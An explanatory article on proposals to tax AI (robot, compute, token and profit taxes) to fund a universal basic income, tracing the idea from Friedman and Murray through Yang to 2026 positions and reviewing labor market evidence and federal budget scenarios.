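# Taxing AI to Pay for a Universal Basic Income, and Whether It Could Replace Welfare Programs

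## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

The proposal is to tax artificial intelligence, or the profits from it, and send the money to every resident as a regular cash payment, known as a universal basic income. It is a response to an expected loss of paid work. If AI systems come to do most of the work people are now paid to do, many households will lose their main income while the owners of those systems gain. Some supporters add that the payment could replace existing welfare programs, along with the offices that decide who qualifies for them.

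The proposal rests on three claims. The first is that AI will cause large and lasting job losses. The second is that a tax on AI can raise enough to pay everyone an income without doing too much economic damage. The third is that cash payments could serve the purposes of existing welfare programs at lower administrative cost. Each can be true or false without the others. A country could pay a basic income out of ordinary income tax even with no job losses, tax AI heavily and spend the money on retraining, or keep every welfare program it has and add a universal payment. Most of the people in the proposal's history argued for only one or two of the three claims.

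### Basic concepts

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a charity, defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment to all individuals, with no work requirement and no means test (a check of income or assets that decides who gets a benefit and how much). A universal basic income (UBI) goes to every resident, though actual plans often limit it to adult citizens. BIEN also published Knight (2026), *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*.

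Two related ideas are often called basic income too. A guaranteed income is regular, unconditional cash for a chosen group, usually people on low incomes, and most US trials have tested this version. A negative income tax pays the most to people with no income and pays less as income rises.

A negative income tax can leave people with exactly the same money as a UBI. Suppose three people earn nothing, $48,000 and $96,000. A UBI pays each of them $12,000, funded by a 25 percent tax on earnings. The first person pays no tax and ends with $12,000. The second pays $12,000 in tax and ends with $48,000, and the third pays $24,000 and ends with $84,000. A negative income tax gets the same result by paying the first person $12,000, taxing the third $12,000, and neither paying nor taxing the second. The UBI's gross cost is the total of all payments, or $36,000. Its net cost is $12,000, after subtracting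 the part of each person's payment that they return in tax. Critics may quote the gross cost and supporters the net cost of the same plan.

Arguments for replacing welfare depend partly on how well present programs work. Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. An improper payment is a benefit that an agency pays in the wrong amount, to the wrong person, or without the required documents, whether through error or fraud.

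An automation tax is any tax that rises when a firm replaces workers with machines or software. A robot tax is an automation tax on robots. Newer proposals would tax AI itself. A compute tax would apply either to compute (the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI) or to the use of compute. A token tax would apply to the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process and produce.

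The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, a tax system that relies on wages loses revenue. Owners' profits consist of the normal return, which is the profit needed to make an investment happen, and economic rent, which is any profit above that. A tax that falls only on rent should leave the investment worth making. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges whoever harms others an amount equal to the harm. Instead of taxing the industry, governments could own part of it through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that can pay its returns to residents.

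People who support a UBI may also mean either of two very different designs. In one, the payment is added to existing benefits. In the other, it replaces some or all of them, which frees money to pay for it. With a $12,000 UBI, a single adult who now gets $15,000 a year in benefits would gain $12,000 a year under the first design, but would lose $3,000 a year if the UBI replaced all of those benefits.

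### Cash instead of welfare: Friedman and Murray

The case for replacing welfare with cash is decades older than modern AI. The economist Milton Friedman worked out his negative income tax in the early 1940s, according to Zamora Vargas (2022), in *Welfare without the Welfare State*. The best-known statement came from Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*. The federal income tax at that time exempted the first $600 of a person's income, and Friedman proposed that anyone earning less should receive a fraction of the shortfall. At an illustrative rate of 50 percent, and ignoring deductions, the formula is:

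payment = 0.5 × ($600 − income)

A person with no income would receive $300, and the payment would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so a person earning $500 would receive $50. Working would therefore always leave the recipient better off. Under a scheme that tops incomes up to a fixed minimum, each dollar earned below the minimum reduces the benefit by a dollar, leaving total income unchanged.

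Friedman wanted this payment to replace what he called "the present rag bag of measures", and expected that the administrative burden "would surely be reduced". He gave no figure for that saving, but he did compare spending on benefits. Governments in the United States spent about $33 billion on welfare of all kinds in 1961, and he calculated that less than half of that would lift the poorest fifth of households to the lowest income among the rest. But the $33 billion included Social Security pensions and farm price supports, which also went to people who were not poor. Most of the apparent saving depends on ending those payments too. His argument is about poverty and the size of government, not automation. Friedman's greatest worry was that a majority might vote itself payments at the expense of an unwilling minority.

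American governments took up the idea without eliminating the other programs. It inspired President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, which passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate, and later a plan from President Carter. The closest surviving program is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the incomes of low-paid workers through the tax system. Moffitt (2003) called it a type of negative income tax on a larger scale than Friedman had imagined, and noted that the number of welfare programs had also grown dramatically.

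Charles Murray, a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted to replace more of the existing system than Friedman did. Murray (2006), in *A plan to replace the welfare state*, proposed to "scrap the structure of the welfare state" and give every citizen aged 21 or over, apart from prisoners, $10,000 a year, $3,000 of which had to be spent on health care. *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) describes an updated version that raised the payment to $13,000 and tapered it to $6,500 for people earning $50,000 or more. The money would come from all federal spending on Social Security, welfare, social services, and Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older people and people on low incomes.

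Murray projected that his 2006 plan would cost about $355 billion more in its first year than the system it replaced, but would become cheaper in 2011. By 2020 it would save about half a trillion dollars a year, compared with what he expected the existing programs to cost by then. The savings come from stopping the growth of pension and health spending, with little from cutting paperwork. Murray's deeper objection to welfare programs was that they had taken over responsibilities that give life in families and communities its meaning.

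Murray later made job loss a firmer part of his case. In a 2016 newspaper column, which BIEN's *Charles Alan Murray, "A Guaranteed Income for Every American"* summarized, he presented replacing welfare with an annual grant as the best way to cope with a radically changing US jobs market. His proposal still included no tax on machines.

### The robot tax debate of 2017

In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee put forward a report that raised the idea of taxing robots. The *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, was mostly about who should be liable when robots cause damage. It also warned that robots and AI might take over a large part of human work without creating enough new jobs to replace those lost. It suggested that lawmakers examine a tax on the work a robot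 performs, or a fee for using one, to fund support and retraining for workers who had lost their jobs. In a separate paragraph it called for a debate on tax and social systems, "including the possible introduction of a general basic income", but it did not say that the robot tax should fund that income.

The full Parliament narrowly rejected both ideas on 16 February 2017. BIEN (2017) reported 328 votes to 286 against the basic income passage and 302 to 288 against the robot tax. The rest of the resolution passed easily, though sources differ on the count. The announcement carried by EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123, while the summary of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138. In that text, Parliament asked the European Commission to monitor job trends and the effects on social security systems,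 and to support digital skills. Delvaux complained that a right-wing coalition had refused to consider the possible harm to the job market. The robotics industry welcomed the outcome, and its trade body, the IFR, said a robot tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

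Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the robot tax its most famous endorsement the same month. He told the news site Quartz that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, and that a robot that takes over the job should bring in tax "at a similar level". Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, reported that the money would fund retraining for jobs in fields such as health and education, where people would still be needed. Gates did not propose to hand it out as a basic income. He also wanted to slow automation somewhat and give society time to adjust. These two aims conflict because a tax that keeps firms from buying robots collects less money for retraining.

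### Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, combined these ideas in one platform. *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang 2020), his campaign's explanation of the plan, predicted that a third of American workers could lose their jobs to new technology within 12 years. The plan would have given every adult citizen $1,000 a month.

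The main new source of money was a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), which the campaign expected to raise $800 billion a year. A VAT is a tax on goods and services that businesses pay in stages along the supply chain. It is not an automation tax in the usual sense, because it would not single out firms that automate. The campaign chose it on the grounds that governments cannot collect income tax from robots or software, whereas a VAT taxes a firm's sales regardless of who or what did the work. The plan also relied on higher taxes on top earners, a carbon fee, savings on health care and prisons, and $800 billion to $900 billion in extra revenue from the economic growth that the payments were supposed to cause.

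Yang proposed replacing only some welfare benefits, and only for people who chose to take the cash instead. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that studies tax policy, those benefits were food assistance (SNAP and WIC), cash aid to poor families (TANF) and Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested payment for disabled and older people. People would keep Social Security pensions, disability insurance and veterans' disability benefits alongside the $1,000.

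Yang's campaign promised less bureaucracy, since almost no one has to prove they qualify for a payment that goes to every adult. Letting people choose to keep their old benefits instead weakens that promise, because agencies must still run the means tests for those benefits as long as some people keep them. Michael Tanner of the libertarian Cato Institute, who preferred a UBI to the current system, told CBS that Yang "tries to go a little halfway on this".

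### Positions in 2026

The leaders of AI companies now argue for some version of the payment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would start with better data on job losses, then add incentives such as wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He would turn to long-term income support only if AI displaces workers on a large scale and permanently lowers the demand for labor.

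Even then, Amodei describes support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", not everyone. He names UBI as one way to provide it and universal capital accounts as another. The money could come from taxes on "relevant companies", a phrase the essay does not define, or from a higher tax on capital gains. Amodei does not specify a tax rate or payment size, or mention ending existing welfare programs.

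A policy framework that Anthropic released the same day suggests that the company considers this case remote. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the framework sets out responses for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, and lists basic income only under the last. US unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promises more and attaches fewer conditions. In 2017 he said that some universal basic income would probably be necessary. In April 2026 he wrote on X that "universal high income", paid through checks from the federal government, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, stressed that Musk means a high income rather than a basic one. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for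 pitchforks*, the reasoning is that AI and robots will produce so much that the payments will not push up prices. Musk repeated the forecast at the White House in September, saying AI would most likely bring an "age of abundance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). By December he was calling the idea "universal epic income" and said it was five to ten years away. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, pointed out that Musk had not explained how to pay for it, and that the Tesla robots it depends on had entered production only in October.

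Sam Altman of OpenAI has long supported basic income, but he has moved from cash alone toward giving people a stake in AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, offered one of the more specific plans. He told Semafor in April that his "AI Dividend" would pay Americans directly, with money from a token tax and government-held shares in leading AI companies. Payments would start automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds, so people would not have to agree in advance on how AI will affect jobs. Bores called the plan an insurance policy. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute replied that it was fruitless to debate an unaffordable new entitlement for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen".

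### Who wants to replace welfare

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Source of money | Existing welfare programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Poverty | General taxation | Cash replaces them |
| Murray | Growth of welfare spending, decline of community | Budgets of the programs it ends | Cash replaces them, including Social Security and Medicare |
| Yang | Job loss from automation | VAT, other taxes, some welfare spending | Recipients of certain benefits choose |
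| Bores | Risk of job loss from AI | Token tax, shares in AI firms | No replacement proposed |
| Amodei | Large, permanent job loss from AI | Taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains | No replacement proposed |
| Musk | Unemployment from AI | Not explained | No replacement reported |

A plan to tax AI, pay everyone and replace welfare programs combines ideas from two camps with different aims. Friedman and Murray wanted to abolish programs and use their budgets to fund cash payments, so neither needed a tax on machines. They expected cash to cost less than the welfare state in the long run. Bores and Amodei would seek new money from AI, and neither asks to close existing programs. Amodei and Musk expect AI to make society rich enough to pay out more. Yang came closest to combining all three parts, but his plan used a general sales tax and left the largest benefits alone.

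## Is AI removing enough work to justify a universal income?

AI has not caused large job losses across the US economy so far. It has probably made it harder for young people to start careers in occupations where AI can do most of the work, and companies have blamed it for some layoffs. But the case for a permanent universal income requires a lasting fall in demand for human work across the economy, and forecasters disagree about whether that will happen.

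### The US job market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards, but hiring was weak. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The unemployment rate fell that month because about 178,000 people left the labor force, and official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year. If firms stopped hiring and applicants gave up looking, the unemployment rate could stay low while work became scarcer.

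The November figures have other explanations. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, thought the country was at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Monthly job figures also vary widely. In 2026 they ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

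A more direct measure comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, whose economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a labor force of roughly 170 million. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the count includes only layoffs that companies announced. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers do not refill when someone leaves. It may include jobs that no software took over, because some companies cut staff to free up money for AI.

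These layoffs have slowed sharply. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, Goldman estimated that construction employment tied to data centers had risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they rarely suit laid-off workers such as graphic designers. Using a model meant to capture more than announced layoffs, Goldman estimated AI's net drag in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

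The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. The report estimates that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the United States would now have about 33.4 million such jobs. It has 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* concluded that employers were failing to hire people, not laying them off.

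Their estimate assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its old rate. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring burst may explain part of the gap. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that white-collar sectors began cutting jobs well before AI threatened widespread losses, so AI is an incomplete explanation. Output in those sectors kept growing as they cut staff, which may have been because of new technology or because they had not needed the people who left.

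### Studies of workers exposed to AI

Researchers can look for AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. The most detailed study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 million to 5 million workers a month. It found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

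Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest, which left employment in the exposed occupations about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

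The paper does not attribute all of this to AI. The exposed occupations had already begun to diverge from the others before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after an adjustment for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. AI therefore probably caused at least part of it.

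A study of new graduates provides similar evidence. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college major by how much of the work AI could do in the jobs its graduates usually took soon after finishing. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper. Part of the fall in earnings came from many graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

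Other researchers have found little or no effect on employment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concluded that exposure to AI did not appear to be causing the weak market for young graduates. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable change in employment where people used AI heavily, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023, with the largest effect among low earners. This is hard to reconcile with the ADP study, in which employment changed and base pay did not. Data on whole occupations can hide job losses among young workers, since most workers in any occupation are older, but that does not explain the different wage results.

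Goldman's analysts wrote in August that AI's effects on employment were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". According to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), by late October a Goldman memo described the effects as spreading beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

### Why past automation did not end employment

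Economists call the loss of work to machines "displacement." It reduces the labor needed to produce a given amount of output, but other effects can increase demand for labor again.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people to prepare tax returns, and software takes over half the work on each return. The firm now needs only 50 people for the same number of returns. If lower prices double the number of customers, it needs all 100. If customers increase by only 20 percent, it needs 60. Customers who pay less for tax returns can also spend the difference elsewhere, which creates work in other businesses. New technology also creates tasks that did not exist before, such as maintaining the software or advising on cases it cannot handle.

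In earlier waves of technology, these effects were strong enough to keep employment up while real wages rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to people's general abilities, which let them learn other work when a machine could do theirs.

Even when employment recovered, the people who had lost their jobs often remained worse off. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, review several examples. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their employment levels, but almost entirely because new people entered the local workforce.

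### Why AI may be different

The most important difference would be AI that can learn new work as readily as people can. Anthropic's policy framework, released alongside Amodei's June essay, describes such AI as a "general substitute for labor". In the example above, more demand for tax returns would then require more computing but no new staff. AI could also take on any new tasks. People might still find work by charging less than the machines cost to run, but that wage could be too low to live on.

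How fast demand for workers falls also matters. If demand for an occupation declines over 30 years, many of its workers retire and young people choose other fields, but if it declines over three, employers lay people off. Dynan and colleagues add that junior jobs teach people the skills they need for senior ones, and a firm that can hand the junior work to AI has less reason to pay for that training, especially if trained workers may leave for a competitor.

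Change may come more slowly. Lichtenberg reports that only a quarter of US business establishments were using AI, based on the latest Census Bureau survey. Much of what experienced workers know is not written down where an AI system could learn it. Dynan and colleagues expect many people to still want human care for children and older relatives, even as machines take on some of it.

Forecasts of job losses from AI range widely. At the faster end, Anthropic has outlined scenarios in which AI could eliminate up to one in five white-collar jobs within four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers, with most of the layoffs coming in a recession. Companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).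 If that pattern holds, today's low unemployment is little reassurance about layoffs in the next recession.

Among the slower forecasts, the consultancy McKinsey expects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to change occupations. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, is more cautious about the technology itself and assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

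Some of these forecasts are closer than they look. One in 11 workers is about 15 million people, which is near the top of McKinsey's range. The most important disagreement is over how many displaced workers will find other work, and at what pay.

### How job losses affect tax revenue

The US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, which fall mostly on wages. When people lose their jobs, the government collects less from them just as they need more help.

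At 20.6 percent, the average federal tax rate for all households in 2022, the government collects about $12,400 from a worker who earns $60,000. If AI takes over the job and the whole $60,000 becomes profit, the government might collect only $9,000, using the 15 percent rate that Dynan and colleagues assume for capital income from AI. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap. Without the cap, this worker would receive about $15,000. The worker may also lose job-based health insurance and turn to a public program.

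Replacing low-paid workers with AI could leave tax revenue about the same or even raise it, because those workers pay lower tax rates, as Dynan and colleagues point out. The threat to the wage tax base is greater if AI replaces well-paid office workers.

### Four scenarios for the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues estimated how AI could affect federal debt over 30 years if Congress did not respond with new policies. They compared each scenario with Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections in which debt rises from 101 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They did not estimate how likely each scenario is. The growth figures refer to total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital.

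| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Down 39% of GDP |
| 2. Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, from work and capital | Down 49% of GDP |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labor force participation down 1 point | Richest fifth, from work and capital | Down 49% of GDP |
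| 4. Permanent job loss | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, labor force participation down 4 points | Richest fifth, from capital only | Down 49% of GDP |

With shared growth, GDP is about 16 percent higher after 30 years than otherwise. But extra tax revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points of debt reduction. About 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not with economic growth. Congress has usually kept much of the budget roughly stable relative to GDP, so the debt improvement may not last. The improvement is also a poor source of money for a new universal payment, because most of it depends on the government not spending more.

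Unequal growth reduces debt further because richer households pay higher tax rates, with the richest fifth paying an average federal rate of 25.9 percent. The scenario with job losses and new jobs has the same debt figure because, by assumption, additional work by other people makes up for the lost output. The figure excludes extra spending on benefits for people out of work, so the true improvement would probably be smaller.

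Permanent job loss comes with twice the boost to productivity growth, and GDP ends up about 35 percent higher. Debt might therefore be expected to fall about twice as far as it does with unequal growth. It falls by the same 49 percent of GDP because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. The authors reach their 15 percent tax rate on that income as follows:

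1. New investments that earn only the normal return face a tax rate of about 10 percent. This is a rough average of 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on structures such as buildings.
2. Existing assets and profits above the normal return face the 21 percent corporate tax and then an effective capital gains tax of about 9 percent. An owner keeps 0.79 × 0.91 = 0.72 of each dollar, so the combined rate is 28 percent.
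3. If half the income comes from each source, the average rate is 19 percent. The authors lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

For every $100 of extra income under unequal growth, the government collects about $25.90. Permanent job loss produces about $200 of extra income instead, but the government taxes it at 15 percent and collects only $30. Faster growth also raises interest rates and some government spending, which uses up the small gain in revenue. In an alternative version, the same growth goes to both labor and capital in the richest fifth, and the government taxes it at 25.9 percent. Debt then falls by 94 percent of GDP, to about 81 percent of GDP, below today's level.

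The 15 percent rate is a rough assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If all of AI's profits were above the normal return, the same method would give a rate of 28 percent, or about 22 percent after a similar allowance for evasion. The budget would then come much closer to the better result. How much AI adds to public revenue depends on what kind of profit it produces, how Congress taxes that profit, and how fast the economy grows.

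### Which job losses call for a permanent payment?

Temporary help suits people who lose work in a recession and can expect to find similar jobs when hiring recovers. Unemployment insurance already provides it, and nobody has to prove whether AI was responsible. But it does little for the young people the ADP study found to be most affected, because it replaces wages after a layoff, and people who have not been hired mainly need a way into work.

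Workers whose occupations shrink permanently need help for longer, even if other jobs are available. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Displaced workers' earnings can stay lower for years after their 26 weeks of benefits run out. Wage insurance and retraining target this problem. In the scenario with job losses and new jobs, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any one time. Paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost $45 billion, while Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone that amount would cost more than $5 trillion.

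A lasting shortage of jobs would call for lasting income support, but job losses alone might not justify paying everyone. Even in the scenario of permanent job loss, only about 6 percent of the labor force, or 10 million people, lose their work. The better argument for a universal payment in that scenario is that workers who keep their jobs gain nothing from 30 years of faster growth in private incomes, so the people to compensate would include many more than the unemployed. The argument would also be stronger if AI displaced a much larger share of workers or pushed wages too low to live on.

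The unemployment rate is a poor guide to when that point has arrived, since it can fall when people give up looking for work. Under Anthropic's framework, governments would also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income. The evidence from late 2026 shows slow hiring and a difficult start for young workers in some fields, which supports targeted, temporary help. But Dynan and colleagues warn that if governments wait for proof of permanent job loss, the owners of AI may by then have enough political power to block a response. They suggest that Congress could pass measures in advance with automatic triggers, like those in Bores's plan, tied to unemployment or capital's share of income.

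## What exactly would an AI tax be charged on?

Tax authorities cannot directly measure how much human work AI replaces, so proposals tax a stand-in, such as robots, data centers, tokens, or the revenue or profits of AI companies. The stand-ins that are easiest to measure generally have the weakest link to lost jobs.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes what a government taxes from who pays. The tax base is what the tax applies to, and the taxpayer is whoever the law makes liable. Incidence is who bears the cost after prices and wages adjust. For example, a store sends sales tax to the government, but its customers bear much of the cost through higher prices. AI companies could pass on a tax on their services in the same way.

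| Tax base | Who would owe the tax | What the government would measure | What auditors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced jobs | Employers | Layoffs, or the wages people would have earned | Payroll records |
| Robots | Firms that buy or own them | Number or price of machines | Equipment purchases |
| Compute | Data center operators or their customers | Electricity, chips, sales or calculations | Utility meters, invoices, cloud logs |
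| Tokens | AI companies | Number or value of tokens | AI companies' and cloud providers' logs |
| AI revenue | AI companies | Sales of AI products | Company accounts |
| Excess profits | Highly profitable companies | Profit above a set return | Corporate tax returns |

### How many jobs did the chatbot replace?

Jobs replaced by AI look simple to count in some cases. Salesforce, a business software company, cut 4,000 customer support roles because AI agents had made the work more productive, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Counting replaced jobs is much harder when a company adopts AI while growing.

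Suppose a call center employs 100 agents, each of whom handles 1,000 inquiries a month. It installs a chatbot, and a year later customers are sending 200,000 inquiries a month. The chatbot settles 90,000 of them, and 110 agents handle the rest. The number of jobs replaced could be any of these:

- **None**, if the tax office compares payrolls, because the company has ten more agents than before.
- **90**, if the company would otherwise have hired 200 agents to handle every inquiry.
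- **40**, if 50,000 of the inquiries came only because customers could get an instant answer at any hour.
- **Minus 10**, if the company won its new customers by using the chatbot to cut prices. Without it, the company would still have 100 agents.

Social Security and Medicare payroll taxes total 15.3 percent of wages, split between employer and worker, or $6,120 a year for an agent who earns $40,000. A tax to replace that lost revenue would be $550,800 for 90 jobs, $244,800 for 40, and nothing in the other two cases. The right figure depends on what would have happened without the chatbot, which can't be determined from payroll records. Some of the lost jobs may even have been at a rival call center that used no AI and lost its customers.

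The tax office would also have to decide which software counts as AI. The call center may already have had a phone menu that gave callers their account balance and a chatbot that answered common questions with fixed replies. Both replaced some human work without a language model. The Tax Foundation notes that some proposals target new AI tools such as language models, while others cover automation of any kind. A narrow definition would let a company avoid the tax by using older software for the same task, and a broad one could cover almost every business computer.

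Agreeing on a definition of AI would not establish whether it had replaced any workers. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* points out that AI sometimes substitutes for workers and sometimes complements them. For example, the same language model could answer one customer by itself and draft a reply to another for a human agent to send.

### Taxes on replaced jobs

Governments want a substitute for payroll tax because they depend heavily on it. The Congressional Budget Office expects the US government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

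An AI tax could be charged to employers when they lay people off. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes both a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Auditors could confirm a layoff from payroll records, but not whether AI caused it. An employer could also avoid the tax by leaving jobs unfilled when people quit. This loophole is serious because young workers in the ADP payroll study were hurt mainly by reduced hiring. A new company that uses chatbots from the start would have nobody to lay off and would owe nothing. The tax could also hurt job applicants, because employers may hesitate to hire people if dismissing them would be taxed.

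Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, proposed instead that employers pay tax on an imputed salary for the machine, roughly what human workers would have earned for the same work. He took the idea from a Swiss tax on the rent that homeowners could have earned from their own homes. That rent can be estimated from the rental market, but there is no comparable wage for a chatbot. Faivre and Cen consider a payroll tax conceptually the most natural fit for lost payroll revenue, but they warn that the "pay" of an AI "worker" may be hard to measure.

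Lawmakers could in theory make the AI system itself the taxpayer, but they would have to give it legal personhood. Transformer reports that Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, expects companies to place autonomous AI systems inside corporate shells anyway to limit their liability. The shell would then be the taxpayer, but it would still be unclear how much of its income came from replacing people.

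### Robots, and South Korea's tax credit

A tax on physical robots would fall on objects that an inspector can see, but they would still be hard to count. "What counts as one robot?" asked Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank. If the tax is a fixed amount per robot, firms have a reason to buy one large machine instead of several small ones. If it is a percentage of the price, they could buy cheaper hardware and pay separately for the software that runs it. A call center that uses a chatbot would owe nothing, because the chatbot is only software. Factory owners would bear some of the cost of the tax, and robot makers and customers could bear the rest.

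South Korea only reduced a subsidy for automation, though people often cite it as the first country to tax robots. In August 2017 the government announced that it would cut the tax break for investment in automation equipment, and the change took effect in 2018. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) described the cut as a move that might slow automation. The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025) reports that the credit fell from 3 percent to 1 percent for large companies and from 5 percent to 3 percent for mid-sized ones, while small firms kept theirs at 7 percent.

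At those rates, a large company that bought $1 million of equipment had $30,000 taken off its tax bill before the change and $10,000 afterward. The government still subsidized automation, but by less. Because the credit covered productivity-enhancing equipment in general, officials did not have to define what counted as a robot.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) gives different rates, saying the credit for large firms fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. It reports that after the cut, South Korean industries installed 28 percent fewer robots on average than their Japanese counterparts. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, also found that automation investment fell sharply in industries with many affected firms. According to ITIF, firms without financial constraints shifted some investment toward employing more people, but the average effect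 on employment was not statistically significant.

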